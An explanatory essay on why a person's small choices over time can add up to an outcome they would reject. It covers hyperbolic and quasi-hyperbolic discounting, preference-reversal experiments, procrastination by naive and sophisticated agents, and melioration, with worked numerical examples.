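# How one person's small choices add up to an outcome they would reject: hyperbolic discounting, choice bundling and personal rules

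## One person, many small choices, and a result they did not want

A person can prefer each of a long series of small choices when making it and still reject their combined result. Someone who wants a decent retirement spends this month's contribution on a small indulgence, meaning to start saving next month, and then does the same the next month. No single month matters much, but after thirty years the fund holds very little and the saver can't live the life they wanted. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice seemed well suited to that person's concerns. The saver is one of the standard cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, last revised May 2025).

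Economists and psychologists have studied the same problem, largely through hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and slowly after that. They have also studied how people try to get a better result. In choice bundling, a person makes a whole series of similar choices at once, or treats one choice as settling the series. A personal rule is a policy that a person sets for a class of choices and keeps to because breaking it once is a sign that they will break it again.

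### From a hundred consumers to a hundred days

The best-known statement of the general argument is about markets and comes from Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University. In *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), Kahn considered the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weather but were slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. In May 1959 the railway closed the line for lack of revenue, and the commuters were dismayed (Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016).

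Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose option x, and the market responds with a large outcome X equal to a hundred times x, it does not follow that those consumers would have voted for X. A traveller who takes the car on a fine Tuesday is deciding only about that day, and assumes that the train will still be there in the January snow. The railway company looks at the total of many such choices and makes one more or less permanent decision about whether to run trains at all. Kahn wrote that the consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises ...".

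Odum (1982) applied the argument to ecology in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland. Nobody planned the loss. People converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and the question of whether to keep the marshes never came up.

Both writers rely on a hypothetical vote. Odum thinks that most of Ithaca's inhabitants would have kept the train and that the public would probably have kept the marshes, but he cites no poll for either. Kahn later proposed a test in which each resident would ask how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service running, and compare that sum with what they had been spending on fares. The only result he reported came from his own introspection. This is weak evidence about Ithaca, but the logical point that small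 choices can add up to an outcome the choosers would reject doesn't depend on it. It is also much easier to work out how the vote would have gone when there is only one voter.

The arithmetic is the same if one person choosing on a hundred days replaces the hundred consumers: x on each day adds up to X at the end. But an Ithaca traveller could reason, correctly, that one ticket would not save the line and that most of the harm from losing it would fall on other people. The single person bears all of X and has no strangers to coordinate with. Kahn's "narrowness" remains only in time, since the person considers little beyond the current day when making each choice. It is less obvious than in the town's case that this could be enough to produce an outcome the chooser would vote against, because people can usually be expected to look after themselves.

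### Three conditions

The one-person version of Kahn's problem has three conditions.

1. The person prefers each choice when making it.
2. The choices together change the person's later situation.
3. The person would reject the total if someone offered it as one choice.

Someone who acts under threat, or whose hand slips, does not meet the first condition. Someone who spends a hundred evenings on one harmless pastime instead of another, with nothing different afterwards, does not meet the second. The third condition, which is the most difficult, is discussed after an example in which a person meets all three without being impatient.

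The philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, concerns a man who wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings, numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each setting passes slightly more current through his body than the one below it, but he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Each move looks good to him because it brings more money and no more discomfort that he can detect. At the top he has $10 million and excruciating pain, and he would rather have stopped at 0. His preferences have not changed from week to week. They are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the final one. Quinn thought that most people are in his position in some respect. His everyday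 example is food, where one more bite makes no visible difference to anyone's figure but very many bites do. Discounting is therefore only one of the ways that small choices can lead to an unwanted result, although it is the one that psychologists have measured most.

Regret cannot replace the third condition, although it is easier to observe. A person with a headache at seven in the morning is judging the drink after the pleasure has ended and the discomfort has begun, when almost any trade-off looks bad. The same person, shown the hundred evenings and the hundred mornings side by side, might still choose to drink. In that case, the headaches were a drawback the person was willing to accept.

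People can regret choosing the better option. The encyclopedia's example is Massimo, who loves massages and can have a long one early or a shorter one later. Like most people, he cares more about future pleasures than past ones. If he takes the long massage, then after it ends and until the short one would have taken place, he will wish he had waited. Yet if he always waits, he gets less pleasure over his life, and he may well find that life less appealing as a whole. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives avoiding future regret a place in rational planning, but he allows exceptions because regret can be misguided. Conversely, someone who never looks back may feel no regret about a cumulative result they would have rejected outright.

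Whether a person meets the third condition can depend on when the total is offered. Someone who would refuse a hundred drinks at noon may accept them at the bar. The usual practice is to take the answer given in advance, when none of the rewards is close. This favours the planner over the person at the bar, and not everybody agrees that it should. Krügel and Uhl (2023) distinguish two reasons why a preference might change within a short time. The passage of time may have brought a reward near, or the person's bodily state or surroundings may have changed. They argue that these two explanations have very different implications for which preferences should count as rational, and that in practice the data hardly separate them. If being thirsty and in company makes the drink attractive, it is not clear why the judgment of someone who is neither should settle what the drink is worth. The third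 condition is easier to defend when the person would reject the total at most times, and not only at one convenient time before the choices began.

### A drink tonight or a clear morning

Suppose a person can have a drink tonight or a clear morning a day later, but not both, because the drink would spoil the morning. The drink is worth 5 and the morning 8, in arbitrary units. Each number is the option's value at the moment the person gets it.

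In a choice between less now and more after a delay, the options are usually called the smaller-sooner reward and the larger-later reward. Here they are the drink and the clear morning. To compare them tonight, the person has to put a present value on the clear morning, which is still a day away. A discount function is a rule for calculating a reward's present value from its size and delay. For nearly everybody, that value falls as the delay grows, so it rises as the reward comes closer.

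The person drinks tonight if a day's delay cuts the value of a clear morning from 8 to less than 5, the value of the drink. If the delay halves the morning's value, the morning is worth only 4 tonight, so the person drinks. The values are the same tomorrow evening, so the person drinks again. After a hundred evenings, the person has had drinks worth 500 and given up clear mornings worth 800, counting each at its value on arrival.

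This meets the first two conditions but not yet the third. Someone might discount so heavily, at every delay, that they would also choose the hundred drinks a month in advance. That person is very impatient, but their choices add up to the result they would have chosen beforehand. The problem arises only for someone who takes the drink each evening but would have picked the mornings if asked in advance. Whether one discount function can produce both answers depends on its shape.

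The example is also about as mild as it could be. Each drink spoils one morning, the person knows it, and drinking tonight doesn't change how much they want to drink tomorrow.

### Successive selves

The person who pours a drink and the person who wakes up the next day are the same person. Economists nevertheless tend to model them as two decision-makers, or as a hundred over a hundred days, and psychologists similarly speak of successive selves. In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold describes the convention of treating the person at each decision as a separate "transient agent" with its own preferences. The economist Robert Strotz wrote in 1955 that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

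There are reasons for this odd way of talking. Gold points out that choices and experiences, including anticipating and remembering, happen at particular times. Someone deciding tonight whether to drink has the drink in front of them but can only imagine tomorrow's headache. Gold also cites psychological studies in which people who pictured scenes from their own past or future were more likely to see themselves in the scene, as an onlooker would, than to see it through their own eyes. The convention is also useful, because economists already have a theory for parties who want different things and can affect each other's options. If preferences are going to change predictably, an earlier self who foresees the change has a motive to interfere, say by making a bet with a colleague or tearing up a ticket.

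An example that Gold takes from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's 1999 work shows how the selves interact. Someone goes to the cinema every Saturday. The next four films are a mediocre one worth 3, a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8 and a Johnny Depp film worth 13. The person also has to write a report for work within the month, which will take up one Saturday evening. A planner looking at the whole month would write it on the first Saturday and lose only 3. But suppose the person counts each film double on the evening it is shown. On the first Saturday the mediocre film counts for 6, against 5 for the good film a week later, so the person puts off the report. The same thing happens on the next two Saturdays, when the good film counts for 10 against 8 and the great film for 16 against 13. By the fourth Saturday the report can't be put off any longer, so the person stays at home to write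 it and misses the film worth 13.

Foresight helps, but not completely. A person who knows about the double counting can work backwards. They would put the report off on the third Saturday, so on the second they would be choosing between losing the good film, which counts as 10, and losing the Depp film, which counts as 13. They would therefore write the report on the second Saturday. Knowing that, they go to the mediocre film on the first Saturday and finish the report a week later than the planner would have liked.

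The example also bears on the worry about dates. Gold ranks the four possible outcomes from the standpoint of each Saturday. Missing the Depp film ranks last on every Saturday except the third, when it ranks second to last. Since nearly all the selves agree that missing the film is the worst outcome, nobody has to decide which self's ranking should count as the person's. Gold describes the conflict in the terms economists use for pollution, with the self who writes the report bearing a cost and the others getting the benefit. When people ignore a cost that their choice will impose on themselves later, economists call that cost an internality.

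Using the model does not commit anyone to a view about what persons are, and Gold explicitly says that it does not endorse the metaphysical doctrine that things consist of temporal parts. The selves come one after another, rather than existing as rival characters in one head at the same time. The modeller chooses how long each self lasts, such as a day in the drink example or a week in the cinema example.

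In *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice* (2009), Jamison and Wegener propose that future selves are literally separate people in how the brain handles decisions. They cite brain scans showing that much the same regions are active when people work out what others are thinking and when they imagine themselves in the future. In an earlier experiment by Wegener and colleagues, activity in some of these regions declined as the delay to a payment grew from a week to a month to a year, and around one of them the decline was steeper in people who discounted the future more. Jamison and Wegener concede that this region, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, has other functions, so activity there cannot prove that people think of their later selves as they think of strangers. The drink and cinema examples do not depend on whether the proposal is right.

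The "as if" version also has critics. Shefrin (2025), who built one of the early models of this family with Richard Thaler in 1981, argues that a behavioural approach fits the evidence on how people decide better than a game between selves does. He has a side in that dispute, but his warning is fair, because a model can reproduce the bad outcome and still be wrong about what went on in the person's mind.

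Gold objects instead that the model explains giving in but barely explains holding out. In the model, someone walks past the bar either because an earlier self changed the incentives or removed the option, or because the person's preferences never conflicted in the first place. A person who just makes a plan and expects to keep to it counts as naive. She thinks the model lacks anyone whose interests extend over the whole period, and she illustrates this with a pedestrian on a two-lane street. One self walks to the middle because it predicts that the next self will want to go on, and the next self, finding itself in the middle, goes on. The pedestrian reaches the far side even though no self in the model ever intends to cross the street.

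## How the shape of discounting makes preferences reverse

Someone who takes the drink each evening, but would have chosen the clear mornings in advance, may be showing a preference reversal, which is a switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one that happens only because the sooner one has come near. Only some discount functions can produce preference reversals.

### Why exponential discounting keeps rankings fixed

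The standard discount function in economics goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937, as Ericson and Laibson explain in *Intertemporal Choice* (2018). It is exponential, which means that a reward loses the same proportion of its value for each unit of delay. If A is what the reward is worth on arrival, D is the delay and δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1, then

present value = A × δ^D

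If a person's δ is 0.5 per day, each day of waiting halves a reward's value. Tonight the drink is worth 5 and the clear morning, a day away, is worth 4. Three days earlier, the drink was worth 0.625 and the morning 0.5. The drink was still worth 1.25 times as much as the morning, because each extra day halves both values.

The same holds for any pair of rewards. If the larger reward B comes L days after the smaller reward A, then the value of the smaller one divided by the value of the larger one is

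(A × δ^D) / (B × δ^(D + L)) = A / (B × δ^L)

The delay D cancels out, so the ranking doesn't depend on how far away the pair is. A more patient person, with δ at 0.7, values the morning at 5.6 tonight and prefers it at every distance. The preferred option depends only on whether δ is above or below 0.625. An exponential discounter's ranking therefore never reverses as time passes, however impatient the person is.

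Only exponential discounting keeps the ranking of every pair of rewards fixed as time passes. This requires each extra day of waiting to remove the same fraction of a reward's value, whether it is the first day or the fiftieth, which is the definition of an exponential function. Strotz saw this in the mid-1950s. According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who began his own work on the subject in the 1970s, Strotz was the first to argue that people's discounting isn't exponential and that they have to deal strategically with their own predictable changes of mind. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, adds that Strotz did not say which function should replace the exponential one.

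### A curve that came from pigeons

The replacement came from research on animals. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that animals with two sources of food divide their responses between them in proportion to what each source delivers. Pigeons matched their pecking to the rate and the size of the grain deliveries, and when food came after a delay, they pecked in inverse proportion to the delay. This "matching law", Ainslie writes, suggested that the value of a single reward might also be inversely proportional to its delay. The version in common use is James Mazur's, from 1987:

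present value = A / (1 + k × D)

The 1 in the denominator keeps an immediate reward at its full value, and k sets how steeply value falls. Ainslie compares this hyperbolic curve with an exponential one, choosing slopes so that both reduce the value of a reward from 10 to 1 after ten units of delay. After one unit, the reward is worth about 5.3 on the hyperbolic curve and 7.9 on the exponential one. After twenty units, it is worth about 0.5 on the hyperbolic curve and 0.1 on the exponential one. The hyperbolic discounter is therefore more impatient than the exponential discounter about short waits and more patient about long ones.

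Let k be 1 per day in the drink example, a number chosen for convenience and not as an estimate of anyone's impatience. On Friday night the drink is worth 5 and the clear morning is worth 8 / 2, or 4, just as for the exponential discounter above. On Tuesday, three days earlier, the drink is worth 5 / 4, or 1.25, and the clear morning is worth 8 / 5, or 1.6. So on Tuesday the person sincerely prefers the clear morning, but by Friday night they sincerely prefer the drink.

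The ranking changes where the two values are equal:

5 / (1 + D) = 8 / (2 + D)

This gives D = 2/3 of a day, or 16 hours. For a drink at eight in the evening, the preference changes at four that morning, when the person is probably asleep, whether or not they expected it to change.

The preference reverses because an extra day's wait increases the denominator proportionally more when the drink is at hand than when it is days away. Waiting one day instead of none doubles the denominator from 1 to 2, while waiting four days instead of three raises it only from 4 to 5. In general, a hyperbolic discounter's preference reverses only if the larger reward is worth more than the smaller one but less than 1 + k × L times as much. Here, the clear morning would have to be worth between 5 and 10. A hyperbolic discounter therefore doesn't always give in. If the clear morning were worth 12, it would beat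 the drink even tonight, by 6 to 5.

### The economists' version

Most behavioural economists use a third function, which David Laibson introduced in the 1990s. He took it from a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who had used it to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. A reward that is available now keeps its full value, and for any delayed reward

present value = A × β × δ^D

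where β (beta) is a number below 1. The extra weight on the present is called present bias, and a lower β means more of it. When β is 1, the function is exponential again. The cinema-goer who counted each film double on the evening it was shown had a β of one half and a δ of 1.

The function is called quasi-hyperbolic because it approximates the hyperbola's steep early fall with a single step. After that step it is exponential, which keeps the mathematics manageable. The table applies all three functions to the running example. The last column sets β to 0.5 and δ to 1 so that tonight's values are the same under all three functions.

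| Time until the drink | Exponential (δ = 0.5 per day): drink, morning | Hyperbolic (k = 1 per day): drink, morning | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.5, δ = 1): drink, morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.63, 0.50 | 1.25, 1.60 | 2.50, 4.00 |
| 1 day | 2.50, 2.00 | 2.50, 2.67 | 2.50, 4.00 |
| 16 hours | 3.15, 2.52 | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.50, 4.00 |
| None | 5.00, 4.00 | 5.00, 4.00 | 5.00, 4.00 |

The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic drinkers both reverse their preferences, but at different times. The hyperbolic drinker already prefers the drink at lunch, while the quasi-hyperbolic drinker prefers the clear morning until the drink counts as immediate under the modeller's definition.

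Ainslie thinks that the evidence favours the true hyperbola. He cites experiments in which people chose $50 after one year over $100 after three, but often switched to the $100 when both payments were delayed by another three years. None of these payments is immediate, so β reduces all of them equally and can't explain the change. A hyperbolic discounter with k above 1 per year would make exactly those choices. The choice of function matters little for the drink example, since either function predicts a person who drinks every evening but would have refused the whole series beforehand. It matters more for predicting how long before a drink that person's better judgment gives way.

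### Reversals in pigeons and people

In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) tested the prediction on six hungry pigeons. A peck on a green key brought two seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds, and a peck on a white key brought four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. The experimenters varied only D, so the gap between the rewards was always four seconds. Every trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so choosing the earlier food did not bring the next meal sooner.

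With D at a hundredth of a second, all six birds preferred the smaller, almost immediate reward. As D rose towards 12 seconds, all six came to choose the larger one on most or all trials, and each bird switched at a D below 8 seconds. An exponential discounter would never have switched. The experiment took 320 sessions over eleven months, partly because the experimenters waited for each bird's choices to settle before they changed the delay.

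They then returned to the shortest delay. Four birds went back to choosing the smaller reward on virtually every trial, but two kept choosing the larger one every time. The discount function doesn't explain those two, so something besides the delay affected their choices. They may have formed a habit over months of choosing the white key, or learned something about the longer wait that made it easier to bear.

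In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. They kept the time between the two rewards fixed and varied the delay before both. As the delays became shorter, 34 of the 36 people switched from the larger reward to the smaller one.

Many studies have also measured the shape of the discount curve itself. Researchers find the point at which a person is indifferent between a sooner and a later reward, repeat this for many delays and fit a curve to the results. In the studies that Ainslie reviews, hyperbolas fit better than exponential curves do, including in auctions designed to discourage people from misstating what a reward is worth to them. He cites a similar curve for public programmes that would pay off up to a century later. Curve fitting has serious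 problems that make it weaker evidence than a reversal.

### Money and work

Most human experiments on discounting use money, which is awkward for testing the theory because the models are about when people enjoy or suffer something, and money received today need not be spent today. Ericson and Laibson trace this point to Ramsey. If someone can borrow and lend at 5% a year, they should value £100 now and £105 in a year equally, however impatient they are, because they can always exchange one for the other. Their choices between sums of money would then reflect the interest rate rather than their impatience.

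A person who takes $40 today over $50 next month may also doubt that the experimenter will pay. Several teams had made later payments as reliable and convenient as immediate ones, and found that preferences over money then became almost consistent on average. It was therefore unclear whether present bias was mostly a product of careless experiments.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore had people divide up work. Their 102 participants at Berkeley signed up for seven weeks of tedious tasks: transcribing rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters and completing lines in a version of Tetris. A task took a little under a minute. Participants received $100 in the final week if they finished everything and $10 if they didn't, so the timing of the work didn't affect their pay.

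In the first week, each participant divided tasks between the second and third weeks. Moving a task to the later date could increase or reduce the total number of tasks, at rates that varied between questions. In the second week, with some of the work now due that day, they divided the same tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. A computer later picked one of these decisions to count, so any answer in either week could have consequences. Everyone also did a few minutes of compulsory work before deciding, so that they had a fresh memory of how dull it was.

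In advance, the 80 people in the main sample assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the earlier date. When that date came, they assigned it 24.12, about 9% fewer. The estimate of β for work was 0.89. The same people also divided cash payments between dates, and the estimate for money was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which choices were included. Participants received the immediate payments on the spot in the laboratory, so a delay in receiving them can't explain the difference.

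Participants varied a lot around these averages. By the study's classification, 56% were present-biased about work, but 29% had the opposite bias and did more of the work early than they had planned. Present bias about work was also almost unrelated to present bias about money in the same person, with a correlation of −0.05. If present bias is a general trait, at least one of these measures captures it poorly.

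A broader collection of estimates shows a similar pattern. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) gathered 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used the same method, in which people divide a budget between two dates instead of picking one. About 77% of the estimates were below 1. After accounting for studies that contributed several estimates, the average β was 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for work. The average for money was not statistically distinguishable from 1, the value for no present bias.

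The figure for work rests on only 24 estimates from nine studies, and there are signs that researchers report present bias more readily than its absence. Less precise studies tend to give lower values of β, as one would expect if results showing little or no present bias often go unpublished. One correction, which extrapolates to a perfectly precise study, raises β for work to 0.99, which means almost no present bias. Two others give 0.90 and 0.93, and Imai and colleagues settle on that range. In the version published in 2021, they still name the type of reward as the main reason estimates differ, but note that correcting for selective reporting weakens its effect. Present bias about work is probably real, but it is smaller than the early experiments suggested.

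### Other ways to get a hyperbolic answer

People's answers can follow a hyperbolic curve even if they don't discount hyperbolically. Suppose someone would accept $85 today instead of $100 in six months, and $85 in six months instead of $100 in twelve. If we combine the two answers, $100 in twelve months should be worth 85% of $85 today, or about $72. But when asked directly about the twelve months, the person says $80. People typically discount more over an interval when they consider it in pieces than when they consider it whole. This is called subadditive discounting, and the usual reference is Read (2001).

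The person in this example has no present bias, since they discount the first six months exactly as much as the second six. But a researcher who asks only about delays that start today will find a discount rate of about 28% a year over six months and 20% over twelve, which looks like a hyperbola on a graph. Subadditive discounting therefore undermines the evidence from curve fitting, which compares short delays with long ones. It doesn't undermine the evidence from the pigeons or from Kirby and Herrnstein's participants, because the delay between their two rewards never changed.

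Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, go further and argue that most of the curve in how people discount money comes from errors in calculation. Valuing a distant payment requires combining a sum with a delay, which is difficult. People who struggle with it tend to give valuations that vary too little with the delay, so they undervalue near payments and overvalue distant ones.

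The experimenters tested this by removing the waiting. Some questions offered a sum such as $50 in twelve months. Matching questions offered "$50 shrunk 12 times", each time by 4%, and the experimenters paid out what was left immediately. The correct answers to the matching questions follow an exponential curve, but the 500 participants' answers formed a hyperbolic pattern in both sets. With real delays, the yearly discount rate that their answers implied fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay. With shrunken payments, it fell by 4.8 points, 86% as much.

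Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic function to the answers about shrunken payments gave a β of 0.85. Economists would normally interpret this as strong present bias, but nobody in this part of the experiment had to wait for a payment.

Two further tests supported the same conclusion. In another group of 645 people, some answers were given without any self-reported doubt and stayed the same when the question was repeated. Impatience declined only a tenth as much in these answers as in the rest. When the experimenters wrote the amounts or dates as short algebra problems and gave people 25 seconds to answer, people became more impatient over short delays, and their impatience declined more over long ones. Subadditive discounting appeared only among people who were unsure of their answers, and it was just as strong when no delay was involved, so it may also result from the same difficulty.

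The one finding that survived is that people became more patient, as present bias predicts, when Enke and colleagues moved two payments four or six months into the future and kept the gap between them fixed. The effect on the implied yearly rate was three to four percentage points, much smaller than the shape of the curve would suggest. It was no larger among people who doubted their answers, and it reversed for shrunken payments, so arithmetic mistakes can't be its source.

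Enke and colleagues' 2025 abstract sensibly limits its claim to discount rates over money. Berkeley's transcribers faced the same allocation problem twice, and it was no harder the second time, so complexity would not explain a change in their choices. The pigeons' choices did not involve price lists. The complexity explanation removes most of the support that monetary curves seemed to give hyperbolic discounting, but it leaves the reversals largely intact. Mistakes caused by complexity would also call for a different remedy, since a person who has misjudged what a distant payment is worth may only need to see the sums worked out.

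### Asking twice on one day, or once on two days

The economist Yoram Halevy's work points to another gap in the evidence. A researcher can ask someone today to choose between $50 now and $60 next month, and also between $50 in a year and $60 in thirteen months. If the person takes the $50 in the first case and the $60 in the second, this is a static reversal, because both choices were made on the same day. To see an actual reversal, the researcher must ask about the later pair, wait until the year has nearly passed and ask again about the same two payments.

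A static reversal implies an actual one only if the person will weigh immediate rewards against delayed ones next year as they do today. Someone with rent due this week may need $50 today but be willing to wait for a larger sum a year from now, when rent won't be a problem. That person shows a static reversal but never goes back on a plan. An exponential discounter who becomes less patient with age can show an actual reversal without a static one. The hundred evenings require actual reversals, because the complaint is that the person does something other than what they would have chosen beforehand.

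By this standard, the classic experiments are less direct than they look. A pigeon's peck was final, so no bird could revise its choice as the food came closer. The return to the shortest delay gives some reassurance, since it shows that four birds' preferences depended on the delay and had not merely drifted over the months. Kirby and Herrnstein also compared choices at different delays, as did Enke and colleagues in the tests that moved both payments into the future.

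Augenblick and colleagues made both comparisons for money. In the first week, people allocated $0.54 more to the sooner payment when it was immediate than when it was three weeks away. When they chose again three weeks later, they allocated $0.47 more to the sooner payment than they had planned. The two figures are close, but neither is clearly different from zero. The work experiment is the strongest evidence here, because the same people changed how they allocated the same tasks between the same dates.

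### Why people might really change their minds

Even an actual reversal can have causes other than discounting. A participant might discover in the second week that an essay is due the next day. Such surprises would tend to cancel out if they were good as often as bad, but people may regularly overestimate how much time or energy they will have. Gibson, an economist at Williams College, reports experimental results that fit such optimism and rule out present bias as the only source of inconsistency. The test relies on telling people about their own past choices. That information can correct a bad forecast, but there is no obvious reason it would make anyone care less about the present.

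Ericson and Laibson raise a different possibility, based on models in which resisting something within reach is itself unpleasant. In these models, a person who takes the ice cream is avoiding that discomfort. The day before, the same person chooses kale because choosing for tomorrow involves no struggle. The choices conflict, but the person's preferences, which include a dislike of struggling, are the same on both days. For this reason, Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused preferences" for the whole family of explanations. They think "bias" implies too early that somebody has made a mistake. Any of these explanations could account for the behaviour in the drink example, and an observer who saw only the drinking could not tell which was correct.

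Recent work suggests that laboratory estimates of present bias may also be too low. In the Berkeley experiment, a participant choosing how much to do today knew that this choice might not be the one that counted. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent, and made the consequence of one decision both immediate and certain. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain. This is a single working paper, but people facing a temptation outside the laboratory usually know that their choice will take effect.

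The size of the bias affects the total because it determines which drinks a person accepts. With the Berkeley average β of 0.89 and no other discounting, a person accepts a drink worth 5 only if the clear morning is worth less than about 5.6. In the running example the morning is worth 8, so they would refuse the drink. They would accept it only if their β were below 0.625. Estimates for individual participants had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so a few people may be that present-biased, although some of the spread is bound to be noise.

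Over a hundred evenings, the average participant could lose at most about 63, the difference between mornings worth about 563 and drinks worth 500. They would have avoided this loss by choosing in advance, but it is much smaller than the loss of the saver who reaches retirement with an empty fund. An outcome that bad would take either a much stronger preference for the present than most experiments find, or choices that do more harm later than the person counts when making them.

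## Three ways in which small choices accumulate

Someone with no more present bias than the average Berkeley participant can still end up with an overall result they would reject. They may keep putting off the same task, each time expecting to do it next week. They may overlook that each choice makes later ones less rewarding. Or each step may be so small that it doesn't seem worth refusing. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

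### Putting off a task

Economists call people naive if they do not foresee their own preference reversals, and sophisticated if they do. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin give both types the same present bias, so they differ only in what they expect of themselves. Naive people believe that from next week on they will behave as if they had no present bias, while sophisticated people correctly predict what they will do in each later week.

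In the cinema example, writing the report means missing a film worth 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the Saturday. The table shows, week by week, what each type of person expects to do. It counts films missed on later Saturdays at half their value, which leads to the same choices as counting the current Saturday's film at double.

| Week | Cost of acting now | Naive person's view of waiting | Sophisticated person's view of waiting |
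|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | "I'll do it in week 2": counts as 2.5, so waits | "I'll do it in week 2": counts as 2.5, so waits |
| 2 | 5 | "I'll do it in week 3": counts as 4, so waits | "I'd end up doing it in week 4": counts as 6.5, so acts |
| 3 | 8 | "I'll do it in week 4": counts as 6.5, so waits | Already finished |
| 4 | 13 | No choice left, so acts | Already finished |

The naive person incurs a cost of 13, the sophisticated person 5, and a time-consistent person, who gives future costs their full weight, 3. In week 1 the naive person is right that doing the task next week looks better than doing it now, but they wrongly expect to still want to do it when next week comes.

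A β of one half is far below the Berkeley average of 0.89, and someone with the average β would do this task at once. But a mild bias is enough to cause repeated delay when the effort required grows slowly. Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort now, takes 10% more with every week of delay, and has a deadline in twenty weeks. Doing it next week counts as 0.89 × 11, or 9.79, which is slightly better than 10, so the naive person waits. The comparison comes out the same way every week until the deadline, when the chore takes about 67 units.

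A sophisticated person with the same β would accept a delay of one week but not of two, since 0.89 × 12.1 is 10.77, which is more than 10. Working back from the deadline, they see that if they don't do the chore now, they won't do it for two weeks. So they do it now, when its burden is 10. If the deadline were a week later, they would wait one week and do it when its burden was 11.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this result for unpleasant tasks. However slight the present bias, a naive person can lose as much as the model's limits on unpleasantness and reward allow, because they can repeat a small mistake any number of times. For a sophisticated person, the largest possible loss shrinks towards zero as the bias does. They know when they will act if they don't act now, so any delay is a single decision, and they know how much they will lose by it.

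Postponement can also waste work already done. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, show that a naive person may put effort into starting a project and then never finish it. This happens when the later stages take more effort than the early ones.

Learning to predict oneself better is sound advice for unpleasant tasks but can be bad advice for pleasures. Suppose the person has a coupon for just one of the four films, which are now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to whoever sees them, and future pleasures count half. A time-consistent person waits for the film worth 13. The naive person also plans to wait, since half of 13 is more than 3 or 5, but gives in during the third week and sees the film worth 8.

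The sophisticated person knows that they would give in during the third week and see the film worth 8. In the second week, they would therefore compare a film worth 5 with half of 8, and take the 5. Because they know this too, in the first week they compare a film worth 3 with half of 5, and take the 3. The person who predicts their own behaviour perfectly sees the worst of the four films, because holding out now seems pointless if they are going to give in later.

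This unravelling is not inevitable. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, three films are worth 6, 11 and 21, and a sophisticated person with one coupon uses it on the first. With two coupons, and only one film a week, the same person skips the first film and sees the other two. They know that if they used a coupon in the first week, they would use the other on the second film and miss the third. If they skip the first film, they will still have a coupon for the third, because they can use only one a week.

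Real people seem to fall between the two types. Some pay for arrangements that limit their later choices, which a naive person would see no reason to do. But many people repeatedly fail to resist something while predicting that they will resist it tomorrow. Ericson and Laibson list the reasons for this as an open question. People might misjudge how present-biased they will be, but they might also underestimate the effort a task needs or forget how often they have put things off. It is also unclear why experience doesn't correct them.

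*Procrastination and Impatience* offers some indirect evidence from students. The more impatient students delayed more in an online game and in sending in an application, where delay left them worse off. The link was weak and not statistically significant for a compulsory survey that they could complete on the last day without penalty. This pattern fits the model, but it doesn't show whether the students had expected to delay.

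### Taking whatever pays more now

People can also predict their own choices correctly and still do badly, if they don't see what those choices do to later payoffs. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between A and B, and x is the share of their recent choices that went to A. The payoffs are

A pays 7 − 5x
B pays 5 − 5x

Whatever x is, A pays 2 more than B. But a person who always chooses A has an x of 1 and gets 2 each time, while a person who always chooses B has an x of 0 and gets 5 each time. For someone who mixes the two, the average payoff is

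x(7 − 5x) + (1 − x)(5 − 5x) = 5 − 3x

so every increase in the share of A lowers the average, even though A is the better choice on every occasion.

The reason is easier to see if "recent" means the last ten choices. Choosing A once instead of B yields 2 more now, but it raises x by a tenth for the next ten choices, so each of them yields 0.5 less, for a total loss of 5. That loss is an internality because the person doesn't consider it when choosing.

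Melioration is choosing whichever option is more rewarding at the moment, without considering how the choice changes later rewards. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) proposed it in *Melioration* as a theory of choices that people spread out over time, such as how often to exercise, how much to save or how many lottery tickets to buy. The amount someone exercises in a year results from many separate decisions about whether to exercise that day, rather than from a decision about the yearly total.

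Melioration can also end with the person choosing a mix of options. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) imagine someone who gets free hamburgers and caviar. The hamburgers are always equally good, but the caviar gets duller the more of it the person has eaten lately. A meliorator eats caviar whenever it is more appealing, until it is no better than a hamburger. Someone who took this into account would ration the caviar and go on enjoying it.

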